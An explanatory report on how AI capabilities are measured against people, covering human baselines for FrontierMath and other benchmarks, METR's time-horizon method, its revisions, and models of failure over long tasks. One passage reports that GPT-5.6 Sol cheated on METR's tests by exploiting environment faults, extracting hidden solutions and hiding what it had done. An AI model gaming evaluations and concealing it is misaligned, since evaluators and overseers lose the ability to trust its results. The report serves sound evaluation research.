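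Benchmarks of agentic capabilities are more relevant to professional work because they require a model to work through long tasks instead of answering questions. On these benchmarks, the best models had only reached the level of skilled generalists. If the forecast is right, AI will go from the level of an educated non-specialist to above that of a committee of experts in less than a year, much faster than most of the crossings in games.

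The evidence for human levels is also weakest here. The lab's list of human scores includes none for the three benchmarks that define the ability. The closest benchmark on the list is OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Computer science students who didn't know the software scored 72% on it.

Four of the lab's ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs the groups were much lower on agentic capabilities, so models would soon pass all of them, and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, so models were still below the average human. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The lab used the six-run version for its main forecasts, but the six-to-four split only reflects where the computer's searches happened to end up, so it doesn't mean that version has a 60% chance of being right.

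The fluid intelligence forecast may already be too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model not in the lab's data scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series of puzzles.

### Passed levels and people who still have jobs

A reader of the lab's first version objected that its claims couldn't be true as stated, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader thought the group names obscured a more modest result, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR had already shown.

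The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. The models had therefore matched the experts' accuracy on a particular set of questions with fixed answers. The lab agreed that this didn't make the experts replaceable, and it promised harder benchmarks and more than one scale. The August version included both.

The lab is right about the tests, but the reader has a good point that the names can mislead. "Domain expert" describes who took the test, but most people will read it as describing what the AI can do. The August results also support the objection, since the models had surpassed everybody on the ability closest to an exam but were well behind experts on the one closest to a job. A forecaster interested in professional work should give the science dates very little weight.

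### What counts as an expert score on FrontierMath

Even where experts have taken the test, the baseline can depend heavily on how the organisers ran it. A good example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, which reported the details. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about 40 people to a contest at MIT. Roughly half were exceptional undergraduates, and the rest were subject experts, typically with a PhD or studying for one. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems with internet access but no AI. Their AI competitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 22%.

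| How to count the human score | Result |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% |
| Average team, adjusted to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty | about 30% |
| At least one team, adjusted in the same way | 52% |

o4-mini had therefore beaten the experts or lost to them, depending on whether the average or the pooled score is the baseline. The average is a little unfair to people, because no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects. Pooling is unfair to the AI, because it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem and the AI only one.

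The adjusted figures are also doubtful. The adjustment raises the human scores because the contest had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. But the same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would get 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually got 19%. Epoch AI's best guess for people was still between 30% and 50%.

The time limit may matter even more. A team of five had 22.5 hours of labour for 23 problems, which is less than an hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of maths several hours, and the hardest take several days. The contest therefore measured what people could solve quickly, and they might have done considerably better with a week. The limit did not disadvantage o4-mini, which needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

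These choices affect forecasts because the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the 35% as a score for its committee of experts. If FrontierMath had the same slope as ARC-AGI, using 52% instead of 19% would place the committee about 7 ECI points higher, which is half a year of progress at the recent rate. With WeirdML's gentler slope, the difference would be 19 points, or about 16 months.

The choice of human figure no longer matters much for FrontierMath itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the benchmark's three lower tiers in June, far above any of the human figures. The model took a corrected version, released after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, so the people and the model didn't take quite the same test.

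### The quality of human baselines

Many human baselines are weaker than this one. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations and found that researchers had used small groups of whoever was easy to recruit, given people and models different questions, and published human scores without any margin of error. Wei and colleagues concluded that the baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises these faults.

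The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites this work as a limit on its own results, and its data contain many examples. The average human score on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine people. The skilled generalist score on MATH comes from one computer science student who didn't especially like maths. Two groups of experts took GPQA Diamond, and one scored 81% while the other, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%.

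Better documentation would at least let forecasters discard the worst baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use.

Deciding who should take part is harder. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would test people and AI on ten broad mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and report what percentage of the sample the AI beats on each. This would be much better than using nine volunteers, but it would compare AI with adults in general rather than with professionals. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, an AI at the 99th percentile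 of adults in legal knowledge could still know less law than every lawyer.

Romero and his colleagues want to measure difficulty against the whole world's population. A question that a fraction $p$ of people could answer has level $-\log_B(p)$. With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. This scale can separate good professionals from the very best, which percentiles do badly. But nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers give a language model the scores of smaller groups, such as schoolchildren in international tests, and ask it to estimate how the whole population would do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered these estimates too fragile to use for its own forecasts.

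Some recent benchmarks compare AI with better-qualified people. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, and its 24 baseliners had research experience directly related to their tasks. The organisers paid each baseliner to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard. If an AI and two experts were equally good, the better of the two experts' attempts would beat the AI's about two times in three.

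The experts in *TasteVal* could use an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for businesses, went further and let its human participants use Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. On most tasks, the better of the two outperformed an agent running on Opus 4.8 without human help, so at least one person improved on what the model could do alone.

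## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

METR measures how long people need to complete each task, whereas the FrontierMath contest counted how many problems people solved in a fixed time. Unlike exam scores, which stop at 100%, METR's scale has no maximum, although METR can run out of long tasks. Using human times also avoids the problem that put average people above experts on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, because a puzzle that people solve in a minute counts as a one-minute task however badly AI does on it.

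### Timing the people

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 ranged from one minute to 30 hours. For example, people needed 9 minutes to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation and 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The last seven were research problems in machine learning, and METR set their length at eight hours each.

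The testers were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked human times.

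When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. It leaves out the times of anyone who failed. Suppose one tester finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third gives up after ten. METR would record a task length of $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours.

This choice matters because only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, accounting for failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' margins of error by 14%.

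Neither change had much effect on the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias that could affect it more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones, and AI has progressed faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### From successes and failures to a time horizon

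In the original study, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR now uses six attempts. Software gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR counts an attempt as a success if it reaches the score that human testers were aiming for, and as a failure otherwise. The eight-hour research problems have no natural finishing point, so the model must match the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check whether the model cheated.

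METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. The logarithm makes each doubling count equally, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. The probability that a model succeeds on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's benchmark scale, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope describes how much the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall each time the task length doubles.

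Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the model should succeed 77% of the time. On a 32-hour task it should succeed 35% of the time. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta} = 16 \times 2^{-2.31} \approx 3.2 \text{ hours}$$

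The same curve gives a 98% horizon of only about 11 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

A 50% success rate can also be misleading, because a model may fail consistently on some tasks and succeed consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely give them to the model, but retrying those in the second group would not help.

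The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

### The original trend and the January revision

METR published the study in March 2025 and later extended it to OpenAI's o3. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. On the best-fitting trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

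METR was more confident in this trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so an unusually easy selection of tasks lengthens every model's measured horizon. That raises the trend line without making it much steeper. But the newest models were above the line, and the doubling time for models from 2024 alone was 143 days.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

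| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of at least 8 hours | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (first version), 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

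The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't rerun the oldest models and had to reuse their old horizons. The trend since 2023 became faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold with the original tasks and 91-fold with the revised ones. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a small effect.

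METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it has no strict rule for choosing them. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's revised horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes five doublings. At the rate of progress since 2023, that is about 27 months as measured on the old tasks and 21 months on the new ones. Changing the selection of software tasks, even within one organisation, therefore moves the forecast by about half a year. The two rates are statistically compatible, since the 95% intervals for the doubling time overlap (129–211 days and 107–161 days).

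### Running out of long tasks

METR's next measurements seemed to show a sudden jump. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, which include METR's March correction to its curve-fitting.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
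| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon doubled in two months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed, so a forecaster who used the 80% horizon would have seen almost no jump. Claude Opus 4.6 evidently solved more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on the one-hour ones.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very wide. Its ends are 3.5 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find the limit of its ability, and this model had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

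Only five of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so few long tasks, one extra success makes a big difference to the estimated horizon. If we estimated the horizon from those five alone, with the slope of 0.6 used above, a model that solved three of them instead of two would have a horizon about 2.5 times as long. The full calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but these provide little information about the upper limit once a model solves nearly all of them.

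The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so it relied on estimates for the other 26. Timing people on those tasks would be expensive. If half of all attempts fail, as they did in the original study, getting three successful times for one 40-hour task would take about six attempts and 240 hours of skilled labour, almost a tenth of the human work in that entire study.

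Errors in these lengths bias the results rather than cancelling out. The tasks with the longest estimates will include many that researchers overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, guessed that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The same errors probably make the 80% horizons too low, because they flatten the fitted curve.

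About 15% of the tasks are public, so models might also have seen them in training. Removing the public tasks barely changed most models' 50% horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. Its high scores on the public research problems seemed legitimate to METR, but a small group of tasks accounted for much of the apparent jump.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimate is good evidence that the model was better than GPT-5.2, but it can't show whether the model was a little or several times better than Claude Opus 4.6.

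OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated more than any public model METR had tested. It exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored, and METR considered none of them reliable. The choice of scoring method changed the estimate by more than four and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress.

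According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week is longer than almost all the tasks in the earlier collection. In the update, Kinniment and colleagues also warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon can't include such work unless somebody decides what counts as success.

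A week-long horizon in November fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. Going from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours to 40 takes about 2.8 doublings, and the update came eleven months after GPT-5.2's release. The horizon therefore doubled at least every four months or so, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal gives for the new trend. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but AI clearly kept improving after the old measurements became unreliable.

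### Testing for acceleration

In April 2026, Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical accident. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures: METR's 50% horizon, the ECI, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and another made from WeirdML.

Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and acceleration as an upward bend or a steeper line. It compared eight ways of drawing the trend. The simplest was a single straight line. Others curved upwards at different rates, and the most extreme rose to infinity at a definite date. Another used one straight line for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before they answer, and a separate straight line for all other models.

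A flexible curve can always be made to fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. For METR's horizons, the researchers first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and used them to predict the horizons of later models. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the size of the errors in predictions up to six months ahead. The researchers also removed individual models, or blocks of data, to see whether a different curve would score best.

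The single straight line did worse than an alternative on three of the four measures. The two-line version did best overall on those three, with reasoning models both starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained them for such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could also have missed a change.

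This is fairly strong evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up. The ECI and the mathematics index don't depend on METR's few long tasks or on estimates of human time, so the problems with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon can't explain the whole result. The acceleration may not extend to other work, since developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

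The test is much less informative about whether progress will keep accelerating. Two straight lines imply a single change to a faster but constant doubling time, while some of the curves imply that doubling times will keep getting shorter. Several of those curves did nearly as well as the two lines on individual measures. The difference is large over a long forecast. Ten doublings take three years at a constant 3.6 months each, but just under two years if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before.

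METR still fits a constant doubling time. It found that this described the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that rises to infinity. That comparison predates most reasoning models.

### Contractors and employees

All these horizons are based on newcomers' times, which METR thinks are probably longer than an expert would need in normal work. An employee remembers earlier conversations, knows why a colleague wrote the code in a strange way, and has seen similar faults before.

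METR compared contractors with the employees who maintained its code on a small set of changes to its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the employees' times would predict. For work inside an existing project, a time horizon is therefore a comparison with a capable person who is new to the project.

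If the same ratio applied to a 40-hour horizon, it would equal roughly two to eight hours of an experienced employee's work, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon measured in employees' hours about 8 to 15 months after it reached the same horizon measured in contractors' hours.

However, the ratio may well be smaller for long tasks. Suppose a contractor needs four hours to learn how a project works and is then as fast as an employee. A repair that takes the employee one hour takes the contractor five, but a job that takes the employee 36 hours takes the contractor 40. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1, and the delay nearly disappears.

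The choice of people would then affect the rate of progress as well as the level. In this example, an AI that advanced from the repair to the longer job would have gone from 5 hours to 40 in contractor time, which is three doublings, but from 1 hour to 36 in employee time, which is more than five.

METR found a difference of this kind when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to widely used open-source programs. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates of how long somebody familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. METR suggests that the estimates may be especially short for the easier repairs, compared with contractors' times. This result is a reason not to apply the 5-to-18 ratio to month-long projects, but it doesn't prove that AI is catching up with employees faster than with contractors,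 because the tasks differed as well as the people.

METR's tasks also leave out some of the messiness of real work. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones, so messiness looks more like a reason to forecast a later date than to expect progress to stop.

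## How much weight longer tasks should get

A time horizon is one point on a curve of success rates. To estimate how much of a profession's work AI can do, a forecaster has to combine the success rates for short and long tasks into a single figure. That figure depends heavily on the weight given to long tasks.

### Counting tasks, hours or value

A forecaster can weight every task equally, weight every hour of work equally, or weight tasks by their value to the employer. Suppose a software team has 640 hours of work, divided equally among tasks of four lengths. Suppose also that an AI has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles.

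| Task length | Number of tasks | Total hours | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 160 | 160 | 92% |
| 8 hours | 20 | 160 | 65% |
| 40 hours | 4 | 160 | 31% |
| 160 hours | 1 | 160 | 12% |

The AI should complete about 161 of the 185 tasks, or 87%. But those tasks contain only about 50% of the hours, because the one-hour tasks, though the most numerous, make up a quarter of the total.

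Each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success at every task length. After 4.4 doublings, the four success rates would be 99%, 96%, 86% and 66%, and the AI would complete 87% of the hours. Those doublings would take 18 months if the horizon doubled every four months and 31 months if it doubled every seven. Two forecasters who disagreed only about how much weight to give long tasks could therefore give dates one and a half to two and a half years apart.

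The example assumes that tasks of each length account for the same total number of hours, which is arbitrary. A helpdesk has few month-long tasks, and a research laboratory has many. The example also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing, that the doubling time is constant, and that the curve continues to 160 hours, though none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours when METR reviewed its modelling assumptions in March 2026.

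The slope is realistic for older models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.54 and 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider gap, implying a slope of about 0.41. With that slope, reaching 87% of the hours would take about 5.5 doublings instead of 4.4.

Weighting tasks by value could push the date even later. If the 160-hour task is a billing system that the company can't operate without, the 12% is the most important figure. Raising it to 87% takes 6.5 doublings, or 26 to 45 months.

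However, valuable work isn't always harder for AI. METR notes that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with the AI's success rate, though METR doesn't know why. If the two are unrelated, weighting jobs by price gives the same average as counting them equally, so value weighting doesn't necessarily lower AI's score.

METR has also tried measuring work in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure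 horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the upper figure would buy about 22 hours of human work. This measure gives credit for partial progress and includes the cost of computing, but one contest with a very uncertain human cost can't provide weights for a whole profession.

### The case for heavier weight

The best argument for weighting by hours is that the number of tasks depends on how someone divides up the work. If the team's manager split every one-hour task into four 15-minute tasks, the AI's score by task would rise from 87% to 96% without any change in the AI or the work. Its score by hour would rise by only about one percentage point.

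Long tasks may also require skills that AI lacks. A person who spends a month on a project has to remember why she made earlier decisions, notice when one of them was wrong, and agree on changes with other people. METR points out that most human work that takes months requires collaboration, whereas the tasks it uses to test AI are self-contained. If AI can't do one of these things, further improvement on one-hour tasks won't make up for it.

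Task length is only a rough guide to which skills models lack. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although a person may need only minutes to assess one. A forecaster who is worried about models' judgement should give extra weight to tasks that require it, whatever their length.

### Few long tasks with uncertain lengths

Weighting by hours makes errors in task length more harmful. METR's March analysis found that about 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 hours or 160. A task whose length was overestimated would be in the wrong place on the curve and would also get too much weight. METR has 26 long tasks without human times. With errors of this size, weighting those tasks by their estimated hours would leave about as much information as nine equally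 weighted tasks.

Giving short tasks most of the weight also causes problems, because better results on them can lower the estimate for long tasks. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The original fit had flattened the whole curve to account for a few very easy tasks that the model failed.

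In its own calculation, METR weights tasks by how many similar tasks there are, not by hours or value. Each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no similar ones. Removing this adjustment changes the horizons by less than 10%.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal difficulty

Another problem is that a longer task may not be harder for AI in proportion to the extra time. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen examined this in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs. They replaced METR's constant fall in log-odds per doubling with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

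$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, $\beta$ is a slope shared by all the AIs, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The curve $f$ can flatten or steepen but can't go down.

They also built a version using item-response theory, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In it, two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It also allows for similar results when one AI attempts the same task repeatedly.

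To test the models, Fithian and Nguyen repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the AIs' results on them. Both new versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The fitted curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

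This is a problem for trends fitted through early models. Many models from GPT-4's time had horizons on the flat part of the curve, where a small gain in ability or a small measurement error changes the horizon a lot. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Going from 2 to 30 minutes also counts as 3.9 doublings, although it required little improvement. Including those doublings in a trend can make later ones look easier than they are.

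Starting the trend at horizons above 30 minutes avoids most of this difficulty. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 reached 5.9 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.8 months, or 3.1 times in the year, so the flat part of the curve can't explain the fast recent growth.

Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that growth either. Their estimates of the AIs' abilities, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's trend may be a good record of improving ability even where the times attached to it are wrong.

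The larger uncertainty concerns tasks longer than the ones Fithian and Nguyen analysed. They warn that the curve could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate. It would take 14 months if difficulty rose twice as steeply over that range, and less than two months if it rose a quarter as steeply.

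### How the risk of failure changes during a task

Forecasts for month-long tasks also depend on why AI fails at them. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate would then be

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failure at any step ruined the whole.

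Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per AI instead of two. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 25% as long. The formula fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the formula would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AIs at correcting their mistakes, although combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

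In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The number $s$ sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the risk of failure stays constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an AI that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later.

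The choice of formula makes a huge difference to predictions for month-long tasks. All four rows below assume a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Formula | Success at 1 hour | Success at 40 hours | Success at 160 hours | Doublings needed for 80% success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 96% | 18% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Falling rate, $k=0.6$ (AI models) | 88% | 30% | 6% | 6.0 |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 92% | 31% | 12% | 5.6 |
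| Falling rate, $k=0.37$ (people) | 78% | 38% | 20% | 7.7 |

The AI is about 120 times as likely to complete the month-long task under METR's curve as under a constant failure rate. The dates for 80% success differ much less, by at most one doubling among the first three rows. The constant failure rate gives the lowest chance today but the earliest date, because success rises fastest under that formula as the horizon grows.

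The dates differ more for work that requires very high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about 20 times shorter under the falling-rate formula than under METR's curve, although both fit the data about equally well. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take 17 to 30 months. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole January collection contains.

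A deeper problem with Ord's conclusion about what happens during a task is that even a perfectly accurate curve of success against task length cannot establish that the risk of failure falls as the AI works. Zhao (2026) showed this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose the AI's chance of success halves with every 4 hours of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 64 hours on the other, easier half. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the average success rates are 58% at 8 hours, 45% at 16 and 36% at 32. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 58% at 8 hours would imply 34% at 16 and 12% at 32. The average falls more slowly because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier group. Somebody who saw only the averages would wrongly think that the AI became more reliable as it worked.

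Ord acknowledged this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao later proved it. In Zhao's model, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 is compatible with any value of $k$ from about 0.87 upwards within individual tasks, so the risk of failure could fall slightly, stay constant or rise as a task goes on. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant failure rates, the fitted value of $k$ was 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

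Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. Fithian and Nguyen found that in 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if task length alone had determined the chance of success. Zhao used this kind of agreement between attempts to estimate $k$ within tasks, assuming among other things that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length.

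None of the models showed a clearly falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise. But in the newer data, when Zhao included only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Even a clear rise could mean either that mistakes build up as an AI works or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI from the start.

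Researchers could separate these explanations by giving AI the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports roughly this kind of experiment, with 10,664 attempts at computer-generated tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a constant proportion with each added unit of length, as Ord first proposed. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. Artificial tasks can't settle how AI would perform on a month-long software project, but the abrupt failures are worrying for forecasters. If real projects show the same pattern, good results on week-long tasks would give no warning of failure on longer ones.

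### Splitting long tasks into parts

These formulas treat a month-long task as one long attempt, but managers often divide such work and check it along the way. Suppose the team's manager splits the 160-hour project into 20 parts of eight hours, and the AI has a 65% chance of completing each. Suppose also that nobody checks the parts, that they succeed or fail independently, and that one failure ruins the project. The AI then has about a 0.02% chance of success, compared with 12% for a single attempt.

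If the manager checks each part, the AI can contribute to a project it would probably fail at alone. Suppose the AI completes 13 of the 20 parts, and the manager finds the seven failures and gives them to a person. The AI has then done 65% of the project's hours. If the manager also splits the 40-hour tasks in this way, the AI's share of the team's 640 hours rises from 50% to 71%. The extra work of planning, checking and joining the parts would reduce that gain.

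Converting 20 unrelated reports to a new format is much easier to split up than redesigning a database. METR doesn't count easily divided work as one long task, so applying its time horizons to every month-long job would underestimate how much AI can contribute.

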